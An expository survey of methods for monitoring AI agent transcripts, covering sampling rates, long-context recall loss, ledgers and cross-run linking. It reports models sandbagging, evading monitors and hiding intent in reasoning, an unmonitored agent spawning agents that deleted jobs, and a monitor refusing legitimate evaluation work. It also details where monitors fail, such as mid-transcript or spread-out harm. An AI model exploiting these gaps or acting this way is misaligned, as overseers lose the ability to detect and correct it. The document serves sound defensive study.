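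The best way to divide the budget depends on what happens after a violation is found. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, analyses versions in which the game continues. If the inspectee has to commit *k* violations, uniform random inspection is still the best choice and catches *km*/*n* of them on average, the same 2.5 as in the 5,000-step example. But if the inspectee can violate or comply in each of 20 periods, complying is half as bad for it as being caught, and the inspector has one inspection, the inspector's best strategy is to use it in the first period half the time. This is because an early catch is worth as much as a late one and the game goes on either way.

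For an agent whose run ends when it is caught, von Stengel's game with *b* = 0 seems the closest match, and it supports uniform sampling when all steps are equally dangerous. An overseer who checks the transcript after the run has an easier problem, because the agent never sees an inspection and can't hold off until the inspections run out. The deterrence result is harder to apply, because an agent that does harm by mistake, or doesn't weigh the risk of being caught, will not change its behaviour in response to an announced sampling rate.

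### How Anthropic samples its own agents' work

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. A cybersecurity commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the sampling rates for two monitors that check transcripts after the fact. One is given only the agent's output, including its reasoning, and the other is also given the input the agent was responding to.

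| Internal traffic | Monitor's view | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding harnesses | Input and output | 25% |
| Other requests from internal programs, with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
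| All other traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The sampling rates are higher for riskier actions, but they don't equal the share of an agent's work that reaches the monitor. An agent's input usually includes the run so far, so one sampled call can contain many earlier steps. This probably explains why, according to the commentary, about half of the text from agent harnesses reaches the second monitor at some point, even though its highest sampling rate is 25%.

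If each call is sampled independently and the harness keeps the full history, a harmful step followed by ten other impactful tool calls has a 96% chance of appearing in at least one sampled view at the 25% rate. At the 0.2% rate, a harmful step followed by 100 other calls has an 18% chance. Harm at the end of a run is least likely to appear in a sample, because few later calls have it in their history.

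Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, describes the previous system and gives more detail on how well it detected harm. For more than 90% of employees, a monitor ran on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands, and each time it judged the whole trajectory so far. The monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, 98% of 46 attack runs from outside researchers, all 37 attacks in a simpler set, and all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include harm. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, catching 37 out of 37 is compatible with a true recall as low as 92%, and catching five out of five is compatible with a true recall as low as 55%.

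These figures measure recall once the monitor has been called, so sampling lowers the share of harmful runs the whole system catches, and later filtering can lower it further. The monitor raised about 10,000 alarms a week, and a second model removed common false positives. A researcher then read summaries of the remaining cases and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the second model's recall. By August, people were reviewing about 50 trajectories a week, according to the commentary.

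Outside checks have been limited. According to the commentary, a METR employee spent three weeks testing the monitoring system early in the year and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR's later assessment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), relied only on the Risk Report, so METR could not verify the sampling rates.

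Sampling also misses any run that isn't logged, whatever the sampling rate. The commentary describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

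At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that monitoring now covered most other internal use of its frontier agents. But the company acknowledged in its October stock-market filing that monitoring did not cover every deployment and might miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

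Anthropic ran into the same problem when it looked for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth because it left out the set of transcripts containing it. Anthropic then ran a cheap scan for signs of internet access over 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but finding known cases again is weak evidence that the search would catch unknown ones. For harm this rare, a targeted search is far better than a random sample. If each incident was in a single transcript, a random sample of one million of the 481 million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of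 the four.

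## Having a model read the whole transcript

The simplest way to check a transcript picked out by sampling or a cheap scan is to give the whole transcript to a language model in one prompt. This takes no training and no access to the agent's activations, and the prompt contains every step of a multi-step plan. The main weakness is that recall falls as transcripts grow, as Martin and Roger found.

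### What goes into the prompt

The prompt contains instructions, the transcript and a request for an answer in a fixed form. Martin and Roger used a prompt similar to the one Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the fact. Their prompt lists the kinds of misbehaviour to look for, like the short instructions described earlier. Guidance follows the transcript, including which legitimate activities the monitor should not flag. The monitor must begin its answer with "true" or "false".

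A suspicion score is more useful than a "true" or "false" verdict because operators can change the false positive rate by moving a threshold, instead of rewording the prompt and trying again. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) had six models score transcripts from 0 to 100, then set a separate threshold for each model so that it flagged 5% of harmless transcripts. The thresholds were separate because a 70 from one model may indicate less suspicion than a 50 from another.

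Small differences in the question a monitor is asked can greatly affect how well it detects harm. In one part of their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues hid a malicious instruction in something the agent read, such as an email. The agent obeyed it in the harmful transcripts and refused in the harmless ones. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52, while monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99. AUC is the chance that a random harmful transcript gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

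Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine models whether an online service had shown one customer another customer's data. In the easiest cases the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, and a 20-line program caught every one. The models averaged 61% balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless cases left unflagged), where 50% is chance. When seven of them were also told, in one sentence, to check whether the value was of the right kind, their average rose from 59% to 84%. These were fairly old models, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 among the strongest, and newer ones may need less prompting. However, an overseer can write such an instruction only for a harm that somebody has thought of.

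### Fitting in the window

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. By March 2026, the largest windows from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI held a million tokens, enough for a 500,000-token transcript. But the model may still miss harm in a transcript that fits. As it writes an answer, it computes a weight for each earlier token and draws mostly on the tokens with high weights. A harmful command of 50 tokens makes up one part in 16,000 of an 800,000-token transcript, and it can easily get too little weight to affect the verdict.

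Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models from 2025 or earlier and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a database for finding relevant passages, so it benefits from this finding, but later results are consistent with it. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens on a test that hides eight similar items in a long text and asks for a particular one. Monitoring is probably harder, since nobody can tell the monitor which item to look for.

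A monitor that has lost track of the transcript may also show no sign of it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a task that required a model to track a changing state over 100 turns. With the full history in its context, the model's accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns, but its replies stayed about as coherent as before. None of the automatic warning signals in the study worked reliably across models. Likewise, a well-written explanation from a monitor is poor evidence that it kept track of the whole run.

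### How many more cases monitors miss

Martin and Roger measured the effect on monitoring directly, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They built long transcripts in two ways. For the first, they took a harmless record of real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and added a harmful command to one step. The command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script, and would be obvious to anyone who examined that step. For the second, they took subtler cases from an existing benchmark, MonitorBench, in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall, and added harmless coding sessions either before each transcript or both before and after it.

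They adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. Since they didn't measure the exact rate, comparing one model at two transcript lengths is safer than comparing two models.

With 800,000 tokens of harmless work placed before them, the models missed the firewall cases 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. For example, a monitor that misses 1% of short cases would miss 2% to 30% of long ones. The models also missed the obvious commands more often in long transcripts, and none of the three caught them all.

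The position of the harm mattered as well as the length of the transcript. The models did worst when the harm was in the middle, especially without extended reasoning. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall episode and 100,000 after it, detection without extended reasoning fell to 5%, even though this transcript was shorter than those with 800,000 tokens before the episode. Detection fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning.

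More reasoning usually raised recall, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it when all the padding came at the start, and Opus 4.6 didn't use its larger reasoning budget. Reasoning hardly seemed worth its cost on the short transcripts of Pramod and colleagues, but it looks more worthwhile on long ones.

Martin and Roger also tried calling the monitor at several points during the run, each time with the whole transcript so far. This helped because a new harmful step is at the end of what the monitor reads. It is the expensive rereading design from the cost example, but calling the monitor after only some of the steps gives part of the benefit. They also tried inserting a reminder to look for harmful actions after every tool call, which helped with the obvious commands but not with firewall episodes that had 300,000 tokens on each side.

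The third remedy, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 65,000-token examples, was disappointing. Training on real transcripts with an inserted one-line attack made the model much better at finding similar attacks, but brought no statistically significant gain on the firewall cases. Training on artificial business records and a policy that some entries broke helped slightly with the inserted commands and made the firewall results worse.

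These results all concern harm within a short stretch of the transcript. Martin and Roger didn't test harm spread over the whole run, which they expect could be even harder to detect. A rough calculation suggests why. If a monitor has an independent 80% chance of noticing each of the four steps in the timber fraud, it notices all four only 41% of the time, and it still has to connect them.

Nobody seems to have published the same test on newer models. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on real coding sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made by itself, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. Each model got the record up to the objection and had to identify the decision. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1. Seven of the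 eight did better when ordinary code first grouped the record into related requests, actions and responses, but the best score was still only 0.52. These decisions weren't sabotage, and a monitor can't always predict what a user will object to. Even so, the scores suggest that newer models haven't solved the problem.

### Some monitors hold up and others collapse

Xu also varied the length of sessions, from 2 to 64 turns. In this version of the test, nothing in the transcript could reveal a leak. A program drew two values from the same list and a coin toss decided which one belonged to the customer, so the leaked value looked exactly as plausible as the right one. Monitors that saw one transcript scored about 50% at every length, as they had to. Xu states the general limit as

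> balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of harmful and harmless transcripts differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The limit applies to any monitor, however capable. If an underpriced job looks just like an honest mistake, TV for that job is near 0, and a better model or a more careful reading won't help. The monitor may still give a verdict in such cases. When Xu offered "cannot verify" as an answer in undecidable cases, the models chose it only 12.6% of the time.

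To make the task solvable, Xu gave the monitors a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, and told them to block the response if the stated value differed between the two runs. Seven monitors then averaged 90% on single exchanges and 86% at 16 turns. Five of them stayed level or improved by up to 9 points between 2 and 64 turns. The other two, Mistral 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance.

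Sixty-four turns is short for an agent run, and these monitors knew exactly what to compare, so the test is weak evidence of how a current model would handle 500,000 tokens. The test does show that short-session scores did not predict which monitors would fail. An average over several models would also hide these failures, because it falls smoothly even though no individual model's score does.

### Actions, reasoning or both

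The overseer also has to decide whether to show the monitor the agent's reasoning. *How Does Information Access Affect LLM Monitors' Ability to Detect Sabotage?* (Arike et al., 2026) compared four setups on office, programming and machine-learning tasks. One monitor saw only the agent's actions, one only its reasoning, and one both. In the fourth setup, called extract-and-evaluate, one model reads everything and copies out suspicious excerpts, and a second model scores the excerpts, given only them and a description of the task.

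Showing one monitor everything worked best in only one of eight combinations of monitor and setting, and extract-and-evaluate worked best in the other seven. Showing the monitor only actions was never best and was worst in five. With GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor on programming tasks, extract-and-evaluate raised recall by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best arrangement, at a false positive rate of 1%.

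The transcripts suggested a reason. Agents often mentioned the harmful task openly in their reasoning, and the monitor treated this as evidence that the user had requested it, even though the monitor also had the user's actual instructions. A second model given only a few excerpts and the task description was more likely to detect the mismatch. On the office tasks, though, the first model sometimes made the same mistake and left the most suspicious passages out of the excerpts. Pramod and colleagues' finding that monitors did better with the full history is compatible with this, because earlier steps contain facts the monitor needs as well as reasoning that can make a harmful task look requested. Arike and colleagues' transcripts had only 1,000 to 40,000 tokens, so the best arrangement for a very long run is still uncertain.

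Reasoning also helps a monitor only as long as it contains useful evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline under ordinary conditions to shorter reasoning. When Astra reasoned at length, most of the difference disappeared.

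OpenAI also instructed the model to carry out sabotage without being noticed. Monitors given the model's actions did much better than those given only its reasoning, and a monitor given everything missed almost no sabotage. However, that was a special high-recall monitor, and OpenAI was not much concerned about its false alarms. The company's production system sometimes failed to give the sabotage the highest priority, which pages the security team.

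Reading the whole transcript helped far less with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on multiple-choice questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, but the first layer of the production monitor flagged almost none of these cases. On coding tasks it flagged fewer than half, and only 2.1% when the instructions also told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. A deliberate wrong answer can look the same as a mistake, and diffuse sabotage is hard to detect for the same reason. The model's reasoning might have shown its intent, so a loss of monitorability does the most damage when the actions reveal little.

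How worrying this is depends partly on how much one trusts OpenAI's evidence that Astra misbehaves less. OpenAI points out that its evasion results come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI relies on monitoring for some of its evidence of good alignment, and argues that confidence in the monitors should fall now, not only if the trend continues. The objection has some force, because if a monitor's recall fell from 90% to 45%, its flags would halve with no change in the agent's behaviour. A fall that large seems unlikely here, since OpenAI's production monitor reads actions too, but the flag count alone can't rule it out.

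The reasoning may be even less useful in long runs. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before release, found preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning became harder to read in later turns of a multi-step test. Users outside OpenAI get summaries of the reasoning, and OpenAI reports that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyber trajectories. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors. Still, an overseer who relies on reasoning should also measure the monitor's recall with the reasoning removed.

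### Adding hints from program analysis

Ben-Levi and colleagues did remove it. They tested six cheap monitors on 1,037 harmful transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model. Researchers had designed the transcripts to be hard to detect. All six monitors used extract-and-evaluate, both with and without hints that software had attached to the steps.

Some hints link steps that touch the same file or other object, so a monitor reading about a program can see which much earlier step created it. This resembles searching the firm's transcript for the supplier's name. Other hints come from ordinary security scanners, which flag problems like exposed passwords and firewall changes. The third kind comes from comparing each step with a list of what the user's task permits. A language model reads the task and writes the list, and ordinary code does the comparison. The method therefore relies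 on a language model as well as program analysis, and a bad list would produce bad hints.

At a false positive rate of 5%, hints raised the recall of five of the six monitors, by up to 19 percentage points. So hints help a weaker monitor, but even the best one, Qwen3.6-Flash, caught only 51.8% of the cases. It's also hard to tell which hints helped. When the researchers removed one kind at a time in a smaller test, the effects were mostly small, and recall sometimes rose.

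The researchers had a model classify 1,200 of the misses from the runs without hints. The monitor had not noticed the harmful action in 621 of them, and in 545 it had noticed but then accepted an innocent explanation or gave too low a score. Hints made the first kind of miss much rarer, so most of the remaining misses were of the second kind. A stronger scoring model helps with those. With hints, recall was 18% when GPT-4.1-mini filled both roles, 46% when Qwen3.6-Flash did the scoring instead, and 51% when Qwen filled both roles. Because the scoring model reads only the excerpts, upgrading it adds fairly little cost. However, none of the follow-up tests varied the length of the transcript.

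### Testing at the length the monitor will face

If an agent produces transcripts of 800,000 tokens, the overseer needs to test the monitor on transcripts of that length. Each harmful transcript should be paired with a harmless one of the same length, from the same agent doing similar work. For the timber fraud, the harmless transcript would contain a new supplier, an order, a delivery and a payment, all genuine. Pramod and colleagues also built 1,644 transcripts that each copy a harmful one up to a certain point, and then the agent refuses to continue. A monitor that flags one of these is probably reacting to the request rather than to anything the agent did.

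The overseer can then place the same harmful episode near the start, in the middle and near the end, and also test it without padding. Because the episode stays the same, any difference in recall must come from its surroundings. For a multi-step plan, the overseer should also vary the distance between the steps. Pramod and colleagues put a harmless request into about half the gaps between harmful requests, but in a real run the gaps could be hundreds of steps long.

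The alarm threshold should be set using full-length harmless transcripts, because a longer run contains more steps that could look suspicious by accident. By the rule of three, the overseer must read about 150 of them without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 2%. With 100 harmful transcripts at each position, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 percentage points. Reading 150 harmless and 300 harmful transcripts once, at 800,000 tokens each and $4 per million tokens, costs $1,440. Finding 150 long transcripts that someone has confirmed to be harmless may well be harder than paying for the test.

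Padding can also reveal where the harmful episode starts. If a firewall episode follows coding sessions from a different agent, the file names and writing style may change at the join, and the monitor may look more closely there just because of that change. To check, the overseer can put a harmless episode from the same source in the same place and see whether the monitor flags it. The content of the padding also needs checking. When Xu built longer sessions, an automatic check found two pieces of padding that happened to contain values from the lists used in the test.

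Another model asked to look for such clues can miss them. Two leading models approved all 40 scenarios in the first version of Xu's test, but a simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A split this uneven would arise by chance about once in 37,000 tries. Fixing the problem overturned three of Xu's findings. In one, the score for monitors that had the correct stored value for comparison fell from 90% to 68%, because they had been relying partly on the size of the number. An overseer can run a similar check by giving a crude program only superficial features, such as length, word counts and file names. If the program can tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones, the monitor may be using the same clues.

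Even well-made padding differs from the surrounding steps in a real run, which belong to the same job as the harm. Those real steps might make a harmful step look more natural, or show that the job never needed it. The five real transcripts that Anthropic's staff edited to include harm are closer to actual use, but measuring recall at several lengths and positions would take many more.

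## Splitting the transcript and keeping a running record

A monitor that reads 800,000 tokens at once misses harm that it would catch in a short transcript. An overseer can split the transcript into shorter pieces, but the monitor may then miss connections between them, so most designs also keep a record of what came before. The designs differ mainly in what the record contains and whether a model keeps rewriting it.

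### One spending limit, three designs

Suppose the owner of the building firm tells the agent to spend no more than $10,000 on hired equipment during a run of 1,000 steps. The agent makes four payments of $3,000 each, at steps 120, 370, 610 and 900. Each payment is a normal price for equipment the firm needs, and only the total of $12,000 breaks the limit.

In the simplest design, the overseer cuts the transcript into 20 windows of 50 steps, has the monitor score each window separately alongside the owner's instructions, and uses the highest suspicion score as the score for the run. The monitor gets the full detail of each window and little other text, which suits harm concentrated in a few steps. But the four payments are in four different windows, and each $3,000 payment is well within the $10,000 limit, so all four windows get low scores. Overlapping the windows would help only with harm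 that straddles a boundary. A window would have to be 781 steps long to contain all four payments.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also describes splitting a transcript by type of content, such as only the tool calls or only the reasoning, rather than by the order of the run. A prompt with only the payment calls would show the four payments together in very little text. But the overseer has to know beforehand that payments matter, and the prompt would leave out why the agent made them.

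In the second design, a model updates a running summary after each window, using the old summary and that window, and the monitor reads the new summary along with the next window. *PRInTS* (2025) trains a model to score the steps of agents that search for information, and updates its summary at every step from the user's question, the previous summary, the latest tool response and the current step. In the firm's case, the monitor can catch the fourth payment if the summary includes "$9,000 of the $10,000 spent", but not if it only includes "paid the usual hire invoices".

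The summary also has to keep the earlier payments through many rewrites. Before the window with the fourth payment, the first payment has to remain through 15 summaries, the second through 10, and the third through five. If each summary has an independent 98% chance of keeping each payment, the chance that all three remain is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A single running total would have a better chance of being kept, at 0.98¹⁵ or about 74%, but nobody could check it against the individual payments.

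The third design, a structured record, works like extract-and-evaluate, except that the first model, the extractor, fills in fixed fields for each relevant step, such as the amount, payee, purpose and step number, instead of copying out excerpts. The second model, the judge, scores the record. If the extractor only adds entries and never rewrites old ones, it can lose a payment only when first recording it, so the chance that the record contains all three earlier payments is 0.98³, or about 94%. Ordinary code can then add up the amounts. This design loses anything that has no field, so if the agent also emailed the customer list to a competitor, the payment record would not show it.

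### A test of separate windows

One small experiment compared reading a transcript in separate windows with reading it whole. It used 553 agent transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, a dataset that METR published. About half were harmless, and the rest showed various kinds of sandbagging. The monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each transcript once as a whole and once in windows of 20 messages, taking the highest window score as the result. A score of at least 50 out of 100 counted as an alarm.

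The results depended heavily on the kind of behaviour. Among the cases that the single reading missed, the monitor using windows caught about 93% of those in which the agent deliberately left a problem partly unsolved, about 86% of those in which it pretended to be a weaker model, and about 45% of refusals. The gain was marginal for transcripts labelled as sabotage, probably the most relevant category here. Both monitors missed all 53 transcripts in which the agent reasoned about parts of the task it didn't need to consider, and all 17 in which it gave up despite having the resources to continue.

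A likely explanation is that windows help when the evidence is in one stretch of the transcript, although the experiment didn't measure where the evidence was. The largest gain is also less impressive than it looks, because those agents were told to leave the problem partly unsolved so that the user could learn, which is hardly harmful. The windows raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts, which is encouraging because each extra window is another chance for one. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of windows and the errors were independent, it would flag about 18% of harmless runs with 20 windows.

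### *Paranoid Monitors*

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, tested a structured record on a bank-transfer task. The agent has to read a user's emails, work out how much she owes each of her friends, and pay them. The researchers took harmless runs and inserted one of four violations near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. They then added irrelevant email and file searches to produce transcripts in six length bands, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. Each combination of length and position had 20 transcripts, and each harmful transcript had a harmless counterpart.

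| Violation | What the agent did | Padding at 20,000–30,000 tokens | Padding at 30,000–40,000 | Padding above 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong address | Paid an address that differed slightly from the authorised one | 10% | 47% | 58% |
| Wrong person | Paid someone other than the holder of the role the user named | 2% | 47% | 53% |
| Split payment | Made several small transfers in place of one prohibited large one | 8% | 9% | 6% |
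| Forbidden budget | Used money from a category the user had ruled out | 36% | 48% | 53% |

The single-pass monitor read the whole transcript with a general prompt about suspicious behaviour and scored it from 1 to 5. In the two-stage monitor, an extractor read the whole transcript and filled in a short record, which the paper calls a ledger, and then a judge scored only the record. Yang and colleagues ran both designs on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.5.

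The main measure is the suspicion gap, the average score of harmful transcripts minus that of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the single-pass monitor's gap shrank as transcripts grew and was about zero above 50,000 tokens, while the two-stage monitor's gap was still above 1.5 for most violations. The single-pass monitor declined most sharply on wrong addresses and split payments. It separated harmful from harmless transcripts poorly at every length on the other two violations, so length was probably not the main problem for those. The running record improved detection of forbidden budgets for all seven models, but Haiku 3.5, the weakest, gained little on the more complex checks.

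### Over-suspicion and missed harm

The title refers to the finding that single-pass monitors sometimes gave harmless transcripts higher scores than harmful ones once the transcripts exceeded 30,000 tokens. The same loss of separation can produce both this result and the missed harm that Martin and Roger found, though the two seem like opposites. Suppose a monitor's scores average 1.5 for short harmless transcripts and 4 for short harmful ones, and the alarm is set at 3. If long transcripts of both kinds average 4, the monitor would flag nearly all of them, and if both average 1.5, it would flag almost none. The gap is zero in both cases, so moving the threshold would only exchange false alarms for missed harm, or the reverse.

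Over-suspicion is much less serious if the monitor still separates harmful transcripts from harmless ones. If length adds one point to every score, the gap between the two groups stays the same, and the overseer can raise the threshold for long transcripts.

The gap is still only a rough guide to recall, because it compares average scores. Suppose every harmless transcript scores 1. If three out of eight harmful transcripts score 5 and the rest score 1, the gap is 1.5, and no threshold can catch more than 37.5% of the harmful transcripts without also flagging every harmless one. If half of the harmful transcripts score 2 and half score 3, the gap is also 1.5, but flagging scores of 2 or more catches them all with no false alarms. So an overseer who reads that a record restored the gap to 1.5 still needs to know the recall at a fixed false positive rate.

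### Refusals and records that are too neutral

When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the single-pass monitor for split payments, it refused to judge every transcript below 40,000 tokens, 80% of those between 40,000 and 50,000, and 86.7% of the longest. Yang and colleagues think the model misread the request to evaluate transcripts as a request to help with money laundering. They avoided the refusals by describing the extractor's task as reading a log.

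But the neutral wording sometimes gave the judge too little information to recognise the violation. The record for split payments had fields for a category, a count, and a list of recipients and amounts, but none for the rule the payments broke. A judge that sees three transfers of $3,100 has little reason to object unless it knows that the user had prohibited a transfer of $9,500. In the building firm's case, the record should show the $10,000 limit next to the $12,000 total.

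For the other three violations, the extractor also had to write "pass" or "fail" for a specific check, such as whether the recipient matched the user's instruction. This means much of the judging happened before the judge read anything. The single-pass monitor got no such question, and its prompt included the sentence "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious." A single sentence about what to check greatly improved the monitors in Xu's test, so the specific questions may explain a good part of the improvement here too. Giving the same questions to a single-pass monitor would have shown how much of the improvement came from them.

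The extractor's prompt also described the transcript as synthetic and created by a person for testing. This was true in the experiment and may have helped prevent refusals, but an overseer can't honestly say it about a real run. If refusals continue, the overseer should count them separately. The judge's prompt gave the maximum score to any record containing a refusal, so a monitor that refuses harmless cases would raise false alarms.

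The padding makes it hard to tell how much of the decline came from length. For wrong addresses and wrong people, padding jumped to 47% of the transcript at 30,000 tokens, about where the over-suspicion began. Irrelevant searches through someone's email may look suspicious, which would raise the scores of harmless transcripts. For split payments, padding was only about 6% of the longest transcripts, although the paper describes all four kinds as drifting away from the original runs as they grew. The extractor read everything in one prompt and could miss entries at 500,000 tokens, so the study doesn't show whether a record would still work at that length.

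### Tracking whether the agent is still on its task

*Paranoid Monitors* uses each record to check one known rule. RGE, the monitor that He and colleagues built, has more general fields: role (whether the agent stays within the scope it was given), goal (whether it is still pursuing the user's objective) and evidence (whether what it has seen supports its actions).

RGE's opening model call lists the few things that must be true for the task to be complete, and the later calls label each step as necessary, supporting, redundant or off-task, among other things. Ordinary code then marks an item on the list as complete only when the step contains observable evidence for it, so a mere claim by the agent isn't enough. The code also turns the labels into a deviation score *u* for each step and keeps a running score *s*:

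> *s* now = 0.85 × *s* before + *u* now

The monitor raises an alarm if *s* exceeds 0.65, if one step's *u* exceeds 0.75, or if certain other rules apply. In one test, an agent finished turning up a computer's volume at step 4 and then carried on with unnecessary actions. Step 5 had a deviation of 0.47, too low for an alarm. Step 6 added 0.38, which brought the running score to 0.78 and triggered an alarm.

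He and colleagues tested RGE on 248 short runs of desktop, financial and clinical tasks, including 81 in which the agent left the authorised task partway through. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B choosing the labels, RGE detected these 81 runs with an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, above 93% in every domain. At least 95.8% of harmless runs raised no alarm. Averaged over all three label-choosing models, RGE's F1 score was 86%, compared with 29% for a safety judge given one step, 32% for one given three, and 30% for a different judge given the full record.

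The judges' low scores suggest that a wider view doesn't help much unless the monitor also has information about what the task allows. However, the judges were prompted to decide whether the agent was unsafe, while the test measured whether it was still doing its task. He and colleagues also designed the harmful runs around the same three concepts that RGE measures. RGE did pass one useful check. Its deviation score nearly always rose when the researchers paired a harmless run with a different task description.

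RGE did far worse, with a median F1 of 18.2%, on 87 runs in which the agent only seemed to make progress, relied on weak evidence, or continued after finishing. On desktop tasks, where a changed setting is visible to the monitor, GPT-4o reached 98.4%. It caught only one of 26 on financial tasks and one of 30 on clinical tasks, both of which consist mostly of reading. An overseer could probably improve detection more by having the software record when a task is complete than by changing the monitor's threshold.

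The runs averaged 7.9 steps, but the factor of 0.85 becomes a serious limitation in long runs. After 20 steps, only about 4% of a deviation remains in the running score, so the four hire payments would never add up. A constant deviation below 0.0975 per step never pushes the score over its threshold. This protects long harmless runs from false alarms, but it also lets through sabotage spread over steps that each look only slightly wrong. RGE also has no field for money spent, so it would probably miss the broken limit even if the payments were close together.

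Code can do even more of the monitoring. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which turns a coding agent's run into a graph of actions and a sequence of phases, such as finding a bug, editing the code and testing the fix. LivePlan uses fixed rules to check for repeated loops, skipped phases and long periods without progress. It can call a model only when it finds one of these problems, and the model then advises the agent on its next step.

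With DeepSeek-V3 on one set of difficult programming problems, agents solved 21.8% unaided, 28.8% with advice every five steps and 34.1% with LivePlan. Liu and colleagues argue that a model asked to diagnose and advise at once tends to find faults that don't exist, which could also contribute to over-suspicion in other monitors. But they measured how many problems the agents solved, and the rules target inefficiency, so this is only indirect evidence about detecting sabotage.

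### Linking activity across runs

If four agents each make one of the hire payments in separate runs, even a perfect record of each run shows only one $3,000 payment, so the overseer needs a record that covers several runs.

When the overseer knows which runs belong together, summaries can connect them. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system that Anthropic used as one of its safeguards when it launched Claude's ability to operate computers in October 2024. A model first reduces each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world effects. A model then summarises these summaries, usually for one user at a time, and cites representative interactions so that staff can check the originals. The combined summary can show, for example, that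 a user has clicked on a website thousands of times, which may be advertising fraud even though a single click could be ordinary testing.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of interaction summaries with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. The test used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The staff graded whole summaries, so the 98% doesn't measure the chance that a summary includes a particular payment. The two-level structure has an advantage over a summary carried forward, because each detail has to be kept through only two rounds of summarizing, however many interactions there are. The quality of the user-level summaries was harder to measure, and Sumers and colleagues don't give a recall figure for harm that appears only in aggregate.

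Sometimes the overseer doesn't know which runs are related. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for misuse that people spread over many accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. Another model then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system adds the request to the most similar group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. It compares the embedding only with the centre of each group, which is much faster than comparing it with every earlier transcript.

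Each group stores its most suspicious contexts without duplicates. If several of them have moderately high scores that add up to more than a threshold, or if the current request is suspicious enough on its own, a second model reads the related contexts together and decides whether to allow the request. About 99% of traffic did not need this second reading and had almost no added delay.

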